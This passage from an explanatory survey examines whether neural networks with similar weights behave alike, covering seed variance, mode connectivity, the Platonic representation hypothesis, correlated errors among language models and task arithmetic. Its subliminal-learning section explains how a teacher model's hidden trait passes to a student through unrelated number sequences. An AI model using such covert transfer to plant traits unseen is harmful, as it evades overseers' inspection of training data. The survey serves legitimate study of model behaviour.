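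Agreement between the runs on these questions reached about 0.7 at around step 1,000, possibly because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Meanwhile, each model's answers became more like its own final answers, so the models were settling on different answers.

Fehlauer's team compared probabilities for ordinary text and found that predictions from different seeds slowly converge late in training in larger models. κ instead compares the models' top-ranked answers, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Many of these tests were hard for small models, so some of the disagreement is probably due to near-ties between answers.

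The runs' internal representations were more alike. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from these representations. The classifiers did about equally well on models trained from different seeds. The runs therefore encode similar amounts of information, though they may encode it in different ways.

Summary statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, also changed in similar ways across runs during training. The researchers used these statistics to divide each run into stages. In models with 160 million weights, one change of stage came at around step 61,000, with a standard deviation of only 1,500 steps between seeds. The two unusual runs departed from the normal sequence of stages long before their accuracy fell.

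Statistics like these don't depend on which unit is which. Two runs can share them even if no unit in one has a counterpart in the other, just as two random matrices can have the same average and variance without matching entry by entry.

### One changed weight

Kwok and colleagues tested how small a difference can separate two runs. They trained a network for some time, copied it, and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both networks on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed, and measured the barrier between them at the end.

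In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change one ten-thousandth the size of the initial weights produced a large barrier when made at the start of training, even if it altered only a single weight. After 0.5% of training, the same changes produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, a change had to be about 10% of the initial scale to produce a barrier.

Increasing the step size more slowly at the start made training more stable, as did using larger batches and a wider, shallower network. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the wider network may behave more like the linear model of the infinite-width limit. But when they changed the weights of a wide, shallow network at the start of training, some barrier remained even with the slower increase in step size.

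The obvious question is whether the two runs end up as reordered versions of the same solution. Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching and found that it didn't reduce the barriers at all. They can't rule out that a better method would, particularly since reordering also left barriers between standard-width ResNets in Git Re-Basin. But they found other signs of a real difference. The networks' representations diverged along with the barriers, and averaging the predictions of the original and changed networks gave higher accuracy when their representations were less alike. Two copies of the same function would gain nothing from such averaging. (For a transformer fine-tuned on images, the gain didn't follow this pattern.)

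Fine-tuning is usually more stable than training from random weights, but more pretraining doesn't always make it more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT that had completed 20,000, 200,000 or 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. On two of the five language tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They found a similar pattern in OLMo, a more recent language model, on mathematical word problems.

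In the ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, pairs whose final weights were further apart had higher barriers, but in the fine-tuned language models, distance had little or no relation to barrier height.

### The claim that separate runs reach similar weights

All this appears to conflict with a claim by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Weight Similarity of Neural Networks via Chain Normalization Rule and Hypothesis-Training-Testing*, that networks of one architecture trained on one task converge to similar weights once we remove the effect of reordering.

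Their method avoids searching for the best order of the hidden units. If W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix, with one column per hidden unit, reordering the units only reorders its columns. The product W₁W₁ᵀ sums over the columns, so their order doesn't matter. For the first two layers, the corresponding product is W₁W₂W₂ᵀW₁ᵀ, and so on for deeper layers.

Wang and colleagues divided the 200 classes of a small version of ImageNet into 50 tasks of four classes each. They trained 100 networks of each of two architectures on every task, for a total of 5,000 sets of weights per architecture. Then they trained a classifier to identify the task from the products, using 60 networks per task, and tested it on the remaining 40.

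The classifier was right more than 99% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. A classifier given the raw weights of later layers instead of the products was right less than 5% of the time. The method also worked on tasks the classifier wasn't trained on. Given one network, it nearly always found another trained on the same task.

This is strong evidence that a task affects the weights in a recognisable way, and that reordering hides most of this effect. But it doesn't show that the networks are close together. Suppose we described each network by 1,000 numbers, where the first identified the task and the other 999 were random. A classifier could identify every task perfectly, although any two networks would differ in almost all their numbers. Wang and colleagues treat a classification error below 5% as grounds for accepting that the solutions are equivalent, but it only shows that networks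 trained on different tasks are distinguishable.

Similar products also don't guarantee similar functions, because the products ignore the activation function. For example, suppose one network has two ReLU units with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1), and another has two with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights (1, 1). Both networks have a first product of 2 and a second product of 4, but the first network computes x and the second computes 2·max(0, x). Conversely, a one-unit model with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 computes the same function as one with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 2, but their first products are 4 and 9, because the method doesn't remove the effect of rescaling.

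Even untrained networks can have similar products W₁W₁ᵀ. With ten inputs and 1,000 hidden units whose random weights have variance 1/1,000, every entry of the product is usually within about 0.1 of its expected value, which is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Two such networks have almost the same product even though their weights are nearly perpendicular. Comparing these products therefore partly measures statistics that the runs share, as do the weight statistics in PolyPythias.

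### How much of the difference is relabelling

Relabelling explains much of the barrier between separately trained models, and in some cases all of it. Reordering units was enough to remove the barrier for wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, while the small image transformers also needed rotations. For the pair of small language models, alignment removed about 90% of the barrier.

Reordering units seems to explain much less of the distance between weights than it does of the barriers between networks. Kwok and colleagues note that weight matching generally doesn't reduce the straight-line distance by much, even though it lowered barriers considerably in other studies. The calculation for random matrices suggests that this is because reordering can't make a million independent entries match. Much of the remaining distance may lie in sloppy directions, but a low barrier doesn't prove this.

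Relabelling never changes a network's outputs, so it can't explain any of the disagreement in predictions. The copies of BERT and ResNet-50 described earlier would disagree just as often after any alignment. Two models can disagree even when the barrier between them is zero, because the barrier is measured in average loss, and models can have the same average loss while making mistakes on different inputs.

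## Models of different architecture that behave alike

Nearly all the comparisons so far have been between models that share an architecture. But two models with different numbers of weights can compute the same function, and their weights can't be compared entry by entry.

### Equivalent networks of different size and depth

The easiest way to enlarge a network without changing its function is to add hidden units whose weights are all zero. Petersen and colleagues show that this works for any activation function and any larger widths. A sigmoid unit with zero input still outputs 0.5, but its outgoing weights are zero, so this output doesn't affect the next layer. A network with a thousand hidden units can therefore compute exactly the same function as the one-unit model 6·max(0, x).

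We can also make a ReLU network deeper without changing its outputs. Because max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, we can pass any output x through an extra layer of two ReLU units and recover it by subtracting the second unit's value from the first. Further layers can pass both values along unchanged, because neither is negative.

Other activation functions can copy their input approximately. For example, n·tanh(x/n) is close to x when n is large. Petersen and colleagues' construction requires only that the activation function have a nonzero slope at some point, so it works for every activation function in common use.

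This fits with Fefferman's theorem that a tanh network's function nearly always determines its architecture. The theorem excludes networks with redundant units, such as the padded ones, and does not cover functions that are close but not identical.

If there are finitely many possible inputs, a lookup table that lists a network's output for each one behaves identically to the network, though it has no layers, units or connection weights. Nobody could build such a table for texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, because it would need about 10⁹⁴ entries. On a smaller scale, a ReLU network with one input and 999 hidden units is easy to build and can pass through any 1,000 points, so it can match any model on 1,000 different numbers.

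Similar weights therefore can't be necessary for similar behaviour. Padding the smaller model can make the two architectures match, but the measured difference in weights then depends on how the larger model divides the computation among its units. For example, a single unit with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 computes 6·max(0, x), and adding a unit with zero weights gives a two-unit version. Another version has two units, each with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 1.5. However we reorder and rescale the units of the second version, some weight differs from its counterpart in the first by at least 1.7. For a transformer and a model without attention, there is no obvious way to pad.

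### How often different language models make the same mistakes

These constructions show what is possible, but not what training produces. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how alike real models' answers are. They used the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so they looked only at questions that both models got wrong.

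On HuggingFace, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict.

Models can easily agree more often than random picking would predict, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and people who get it wrong choose them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. Two people who answer independently and both get it wrong would then give the same answer about 54% of the time. So agreement of 60% doesn't by itself mean that the models have much in common beyond getting the same questions wrong.

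In a regression on the HuggingFace data, sharing a base architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing a developer with 6.6 points more. When both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, predicted agreement was 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13.5 points higher on Helm. The Helm regression could not include architecture because many of the models there are proprietary.

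Part of the effect of accuracy may come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of questions, and two very good models answer those questions correctly. If each also makes real mistakes on another 7%, then 30% of the answers marked wrong for each model are correct answers that it shares with the other. Such answers would make up a much smaller share of a weak model's marked errors.

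Agreement on errors matters in practice. Developers often use one language model to grade another, and Kim's group found that such judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. The group also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. (Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the models were right to agree.)

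### Transformers and state-space models on the same text

Most models on these leaderboards are transformers, so "different architecture" often means a fairly small difference in design. A harder test compares transformers with models that have no attention, such as Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. Both read a text one token at a time and keep a summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token.

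Comparing published models of different architectures doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) notes that the Mamba models it studies also differ from the others in training data, size, tokeniser and competence. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoided most of these problems by training their own models. For each of six random seeds, they trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same passages in the same order, with the same tokeniser. The models had 130 to 169 million weights.

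They then recorded the log-probability that each model gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. From training step 80 onwards, the correlation between any two models' log-probabilities was at least 0.93, whether or not the models had the same architecture. In all three types, predictions first followed how common each word is, then how often it follows the previous word, then how often it follows the previous two words, and so on.

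A correlation of 0.93 still allows sizeable differences. If the log-probabilities in both models have a standard deviation of 3, their probabilities for a word would typically differ by a factor of about three. Much of the agreement also reflects simple properties of text that any competent model would pick up. Michaelov and colleagues could explain up to 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities from a word's frequency, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close it is in meaning to its context.

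Training lasted only 4,000 steps, or about two billion tokens, less than 1% of the data used to train each PolyPythias model. So the experiment is good evidence that architecture matters little for the early, statistical part of learning a language. It doesn't show whether large transformers and large state-space models would reason alike or make the same mistakes on difficult questions.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

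*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models that behave alike increasingly work alike inside too. It proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality in their representations. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the models supposedly recover the world that produced them.

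The hypothesis is about representations, not weights. Huh and colleagues note that the weight spaces of different architectures may not be compatible at all. Representations of different lengths can't be compared entry by entry either, so they compare which inputs each model treats as similar:

1. Give both models the same n items.
2. For each item, find the k others whose representations are most similar to it in each model.
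3. Count how many of these neighbours the two models have in common, and divide by k.
4. Average over all items.

If two models share 3 of an item's 10 nearest neighbours, that item scores 0.3. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They found each picture's nearest neighbours among the pictures and its caption's nearest neighbours among the captions, then counted how many of the neighbouring captions belonged to the neighbouring pictures.

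Huh's group compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Models that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weak models differed from those of the strong models and from each other. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. Other researchers had found that a simple learned map can sometimes connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, and the combined network still works.

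The proposed explanation is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations. Larger models can also represent more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Both arguments assume that useful representations are scarce. The copying networks of Braun and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because very different hidden vectors produced the same outputs. The explanation therefore holds only if training favours some of these solutions over others.

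#### Is the measured convergence real?

Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four researchers behind the hypothesis, thinks they are wrong. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), he objects that Wikipedia pictures and their captions contain much the same information by design, whereas most of what we see is hard to put into words. Phillip Isola, the hypothesis's senior author, replies that science looks for universals, so cases where models agree are more interesting than cases where they don't. That is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but it doesn't answer Efros's objection, because a few favourable datasets can't establish a general claim.

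Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity measurements could make larger models seem to converge when they don't. Some similarity scores go up when representations have more entries, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

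To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. They set the new zero at the score that shuffled data exceeded only 5% of the time. If that score is 0.4, a raw similarity of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

This correction removed much of the trend for CKA, which compares two models' complete tables of similarities. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger's group therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them. This hypothesis still fits the evidence that Huh's group relied on most. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points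 out that counting shared neighbours does not constrain distances, although the idealised theory behind the Platonic hypothesis implies that distances should match as well.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt even that vision and language models agree on which items are nearest neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 pictures. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a car photo may be the only other car, so both models will find it. With millions of pictures, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model might pick a caption about the same make.

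Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest neighbours of items in one vision model and one language model. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that the models had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept far more of their agreement, so the larger collection hadn't simply made the test impossible. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours, agreement between pictures and text stayed stable. The two models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

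The Aristotelian result is based on ten neighbours out of 1,024, about 1% of the collection, so what Gröger's group calls local is coarse by the standards of a large dataset.

The trend for more able models to be more alike is also in doubt. Koepke's team tested 55 language models and found that the newer ones didn't continue the original trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued it on tests closer to next-word prediction. All these comparisons used one family of vision models, so they don't rule out further convergence if vision models improve as well.

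*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence isn't only local. The paper links all the items into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects them all, and counts how many links two models' trees share. This overlap also rose with the models' ability after the correction for chance. The trend weakened when shared links also had to match in length, and it flattened out at the strictest settings.

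The tree is partly a local measure, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of all the links. The strict settings also give very little credit for near matches. Even at the middle setting, two distances that differ by 10% count for less than a ten-thousandth of a perfect match. The result supports the view that models agree more on which items are related than on exact distances, but it doesn't show that their distances are unrelated.

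The dispute is mostly about comparing representations of images with representations of text. Models given the same kind of input can have very similar representations. Koepke's group gave the same image captions to six language models from different families and compared how each model ranked the distances between captions within a category. The rank correlations between models were 0.94 to 0.98.

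### What "the same point" means

In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), James Betker, then at OpenAI, claims from experience training many generative models that nearly all models with enough weights, trained for long enough on the same dataset, converge "to the same point". In Betker's view, architecture and training method affect only how efficiently models reach that point.

The point where Betker says models meet can't be a setting of the weights, because the post's examples are image generators with different architectures. Betker reports that large convolutional networks produce the same images as transformers, and that models that build an image piece by piece produce the same images as models that gradually remove noise. This evidence is about outputs, and the post doesn't discuss internal representations. Willison (2024) quotes the post without these examples, which makes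 it easier to misread the point as one in weight space.

Two language models that both come close to the lowest possible loss must make similar predictions, whatever their architectures. A model's average loss on new text is the KL divergence of its predictions from the true probabilities, plus an amount that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. If both models come within 0.0002 nats of the lowest possible loss, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probabilities they give to any set of possible next tokens differ by at most 0.02 on average.

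But this holds only for text from the same source as the training data, and we don't know how close real models are to the lowest possible loss. The copies of BERT described earlier shared an architecture and fine-tuning data, yet they behaved very differently on unusual sentences. Betker could reply that they were too small or needed more training, but unless we can say what size and how much training are enough, the same reply could be made to any counterexample. Betker's post also gives no measurements, so we can't tell how similar the images were. The claim that the dataset alone determines behaviour goes well beyond the evidence.

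### Why separately built models come out alike

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for why models of different architecture behave alike, since developers train on much of the same internet text. Michaelov's experiment shows that shared data and a shared objective are together enough to produce strong agreement between different architectures. It can't separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, because all the models learned to predict the next word.

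The 78 vision models had various objectives, yet the strong ones had similar representations, so a shared objective doesn't seem to be necessary. The objective still has some effect. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained with captions agreed more with language models than other vision models did, and that this agreement fell after further training on image classification.

The Platonic hypothesis holds only if models converge because of shared structure in the world. As Quanta Magazine explains, models that converge after training on the same data may only be learning the quirks of that dataset. Convergence between models trained on different datasets is better evidence, and convergence between vision and language models is better still, so it matters that the agreement between pictures and text turned out to be coarse. We would expect models that learn the world's structure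 to agree on broad categories such as cats and cars, but Koepke's group point out that we would also expect this from models trained on overlapping internet data.

Physics may offer a cleaner test, because captions written by people can't explain similarities between models of how atoms interact. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a comparison of seven such models. Independent teams built them with different designs and data, yet the models organised atomic environments in very similar ways and preserved patterns from the periodic table. Such models often learn from similar quantum-mechanical calculations, though, so their data may be less independent than it appears.

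Some models are also alike because they learned from one another's outputs. *NinaXander* (2026) connects an RWKV model to a model from another architecture family. It reports that both learned to follow instructions from data that included Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. One model also learned from GPT-4's answers to the same instructions that appear in the other's data. Developers sometimes copy behaviour across architectures on purpose, and *Attention to Mamba* (2026) gives a recipe for doing this from transformers to Mamba models.

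Copying of this kind is hard to detect from outside because companies rarely publish their training data. Kim and colleagues' regression included developer and architecture, but not overlap in training data or the use of other models' outputs. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. In PolyPythias, small models that shared training data and differed only in their random seed agreed much less than this, so shared data alone is an unlikely explanation. The two models may have a common origin, or one may have learned from the other, but we can't determine which from their answers.

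## When closeness of weights does predict behaviour

Developers often want to compare a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself, or two fine-tuned copies with each other. Similar weights are much better evidence of similar behaviour in these cases than for two models trained separately. The inference is reasonable under these conditions:

- The models have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other.
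- They share a base model, so matching weights play matching roles.
- The distance between them is small compared with how sensitive their outputs are to the weights.
- If the distance is larger than that, we know what a change in that direction does.

A common base matters because an update learned on one base may do almost nothing on another, even if the two bases behave identically. For example, the one-unit model v·max(0, u·x) has slope 6 for positive x both when u = 2 and v = 3 and when u = 200 and v = 0.03. Adding 1 to u raises the slope to 9 in the first case but only to 6.03 in the second.

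According to *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024), networks usually end up linearly connected even if they share only about the first 10% of training and then see the data in different orders. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) names only one other common way to get linear connectivity, which is to align the models' hidden units after training.

Even when two models share a base, we need something like the Fisher formula to judge whether a given distance between their weights is small. The formula weighs each direction by how much the predictions change when the weights move along it.

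### Basins that separate strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned lie in separate basins. Juneja's team also fine-tuned another 100 copies to spot duplicate questions from the website Quora and 48 to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

They measured the convexity gap between each pair of models on ordinary test examples. This gap is the highest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between the two models' weights. Grouping models with small gaps between them gave two clusters for each task.

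| Task and score | Ordinary examples: larger cluster | Ordinary examples: smaller cluster | Unusual examples: larger cluster | Unusual examples: smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Duplicate questions (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammaticality (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The first task gives the clearest result. The unusual examples were the HANS pairs that mislead models relying on shared words. All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored below about 16% on these pairs. The larger cluster did better, but its 30% is still worse than guessing. Its models tended to use a different shortcut, treating any complete phrase in the first sentence as something the sentence implies.

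The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. For duplicate questions, the gap between the clusters, relative to the spread within the larger one, was wider on ordinary examples than on unusual ones. The clusters may therefore mostly reflect how good the models were. For grammaticality, the smaller cluster contained only one model.

Straight-line distance between the weights also predicted how the models generalised. Distance has little meaning for separately trained networks, but these copies started from the same pretrained weights. Juneja and colleagues used the methods of Git Re-Basin to look for a better order of the units within attention heads, and found that the original order gave the best match. We would expect this if corresponding weights keep the same role in copies that share a starting point.

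The clusters also formed early in training. Among the models trained on duplicate questions, those near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one, but those near the smaller cluster's centre became more firmly settled there. A model's shortcut may therefore be predictable before training ends.

However, a barrier doesn't always mark a difference in strategy. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar height between them, but the copies formed no clear clusters.

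#### Images with a misleading box

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, built a shortcut into CIFAR-10 images by adding a small box whose position depended on the class, so a network could classify an image by its content or by the box. They then moved the box, removed it, or replaced the image behind it. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same set of changes leaves their performance unaffected.

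"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" conjectures that if two trained models aren't linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries, they must use different mechanisms to make their predictions. It proves this for a simplified problem and a network with one hidden layer. In experiments with larger networks, some models relied on a box added to the images as a cue to the class, and others ignored it. There were barriers between the two kinds of model that reordering the neurons didn't remove.

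The fine-tuning results are the most direct evidence about closeness of weights. Lubana's group trained networks on images with boxes that indicated the class, then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With a small or medium step size, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their starting points and still relied on the box to classify images. One network had trained on data in which 60% of the images had boxes. After fine-tuning on 2,500 images without boxes, it correctly classified 76% of such images, but only 24% of images with a box in a random place. When the group replaced the image and kept the box, the network gave the class that the box indicated 83% of the time.

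The group then used a method designed to create a barrier between the old and new weights. The resulting network scored 74% without a box and 73% with a random one, and it followed the box only 9% of the time. The method also trains the network to represent images with and without boxes in the same way, so the result doesn't show that the barrier alone caused the change. The group found that both parts of the method were needed.

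The conjecture doesn't imply that linearly connected models use the same strategy. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and the correct output is their common value. The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits perfectly with weights (1, 0), (0, 1), or any weighted average of the two, so there is no barrier between them. But the first model relies on x₁ and the second on x₂, so they disagree whenever the inputs differ. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions of this kind.

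A curved path of low loss between two models is even weaker evidence that they behave alike. Juneja's team found paths between their two clusters along which the ordinary loss hardly changed while the loss on HANS rose and fell. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* describes a path between two language models trained on Wikipedia text with different optimisers. Along that path, the loss on Wikipedia text stayed nearly level, but the loss on stories fell below the average of the two models' losses.

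All these experiments on shortcuts used models that are small by current standards. No comparable test on a large language model seems to have been published, so it's unclear whether linear connectivity would distinguish between strategies in larger models.

### Subliminal learning

Models with a common base can also pass on behaviour through data that appear to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment:

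1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that refers to owls.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it now tends to name owls.

The effect is strongest when the teacher and student share a base model. A short calculation shows why. Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model, and suppose training has moved the teacher's weights to θ₀ + εΔ, where ε is small. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs used for teaching, with one row per output and one column per weight.

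1. The teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by approximately εJΔ.
2. The student starts at θ₀, so this is also the gap between the student and the teacher.
3. If the student takes one step of gradient descent on the squared gap, its weights move in proportion to JᵀJΔ.
4. The inner product of this step with Δ is Δ·JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative.

So the student's first step points at least partly towards the teacher unless JΔ = 0, meaning that the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs used for teaching. Even then, the step does not point away from the teacher.

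For example, suppose a base model has two weights, p and q. Its tendency to name owls is p, and it also produces a number equal to p + q. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its p by 0.1, which raises its number by 0.1. A student that starts from the same base model can match the teacher's number by raising p and q by 0.05 each, which is what gradient descent does. The student then gains half the teacher's added preference for owls, although it was trained only on the number.

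Suppose a student with a different base also produces the number p + q, but its tendency to name owls is −p. The same training lowers that tendency. For unrelated bases, the calculation gives no reason to expect the trait to transfer in either direction.

#### What the calculation leaves out

The result covers only one small step, and gives its direction but not its size. It also assumes that the student matches the teacher's numerical outputs, whereas in the owl experiment the student learns from sampled text. If Δ was a gradient step that strengthened the trait, the student's step strengthens it too, at least to first order. But if Δ includes other changes, the student may move towards the teacher by picking those up instead of the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student can move further towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own.

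*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens over many training steps. The teacher model learned to recognise handwritten digits and also had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same random weights and learned only to match the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It was never trained on digits, but on average it recognised 55% of them, compared with 10% by guessing.

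The step that improved the student's match to the teacher also helped with digits 78% of the time. The average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.0075, so the effect came from a slight bias that persisted through training. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows that the gradients align less when there are few extra outputs relative to the width of the last hidden layer, which may explain the small value here.

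When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each training step that helped with digits, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10%, but it matched the extra outputs as well as before. This intervention blocks first-order learning of digits by design, so the result mainly shows that higher-order effects weren't strong enough to replace that learning.

The calculation also does not match the owl experiment in a more basic way. The teacher in that experiment has exactly the same weights as the base model and differs only in its instructions, so Δ is zero.

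Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that closes most of this gap. They find that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, which is a vector that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding a fixed vector at one layer has the same effect as changing the biases there, so the instructed teacher behaves roughly like a model with slightly different weights. (*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that more general forms of steering and fine-tuning can express different functions.)

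This was tested on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. When the steering vector was removed from the teacher while it generated numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Training also shifted the student's internal activity in nearly the same direction as the teacher's, and undoing this shift removed more than half of the trait. In Qwen, steering didn't work at all for four animals, and the traits for those animals also failed to transfer.

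### When a common base is neither necessary nor enough

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning doesn't require the teacher and student to share their initial weights, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does. They trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, along with control students whose teachers had no such preference. They then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

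| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successful runs than chance would produce, but the effect is much larger when the teacher and student come from the same model. A common base therefore isn't necessary, though it helps a lot. (The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students somewhat worse at predicting text.)

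Part of the signal is simpler than the calculation above suggests. Tang and colleagues generated number sequences that matched how often the teacher used each number but were otherwise random. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer within a model in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Models that learned from similar text may share some associations between numbers and words, which would let such a signal pass between them, but this is only a guess.

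Transfer can also be weak between models with a common base. Tang's team took snapshots of a model during pretraining and used each one as both teacher and student. The two had identical weights, but transfer was weak until late in pretraining. When the team paired different snapshots, they could predict most of the results by giving each snapshot one score as a teacher and another as a student. Swapping the teacher and student could also change the transfer a lot, which weight distance can't explain because it is the same in both directions.

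In another experiment, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Traits passed between most pairs of different models, with no consistent advantage for pairs from the same base. But these probabilities included those of the animal names, and when the group removed the names, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites another exception, in which traits passed between models through answers on a broad range of topics. Both exceptions use data that can carry more meaning than plain numbers.

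#### The same student under different instructions

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, question how robust the effect is. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. For each weight matrix W₀, the new matrix is W₀ plus a multiple of BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and r is the adapter's rank. A low rank restricts the changes that training can make.

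In experiments on Qwen, Blank's group found that subliminal learning was strongest with adapters of intermediate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang's team did get transfer with full training in a small Pythia model, so adapters aren't always necessary. Blank's group also concluded that transfer requires an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, but Tang's team got transfer with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate.

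Nief and colleagues also found that whether a student shows a trait can depend on a single instruction. They fine-tuned students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with an opening instruction that told the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same opening, one set of students mentioned wolves in 98% of answers about favourite animals. When the opening said "Qwen" instead, the same students, with the same weights, did so in only 1%. Even if closeness to a teacher's weights does give a student the teacher's trait, a test with a different opening from the one used in training could miss it.

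### Adding and subtracting weight changes

If models share a base, we can treat the change that fine-tuning makes as an object in its own right. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector τ as the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights. Adding λτ to a model of the same architecture applies the change with strength λ. With λ = 1 on the original base, this simply gives the fine-tuned model. The more interesting operations are:

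- adding two task vectors, to get a model that can do both tasks
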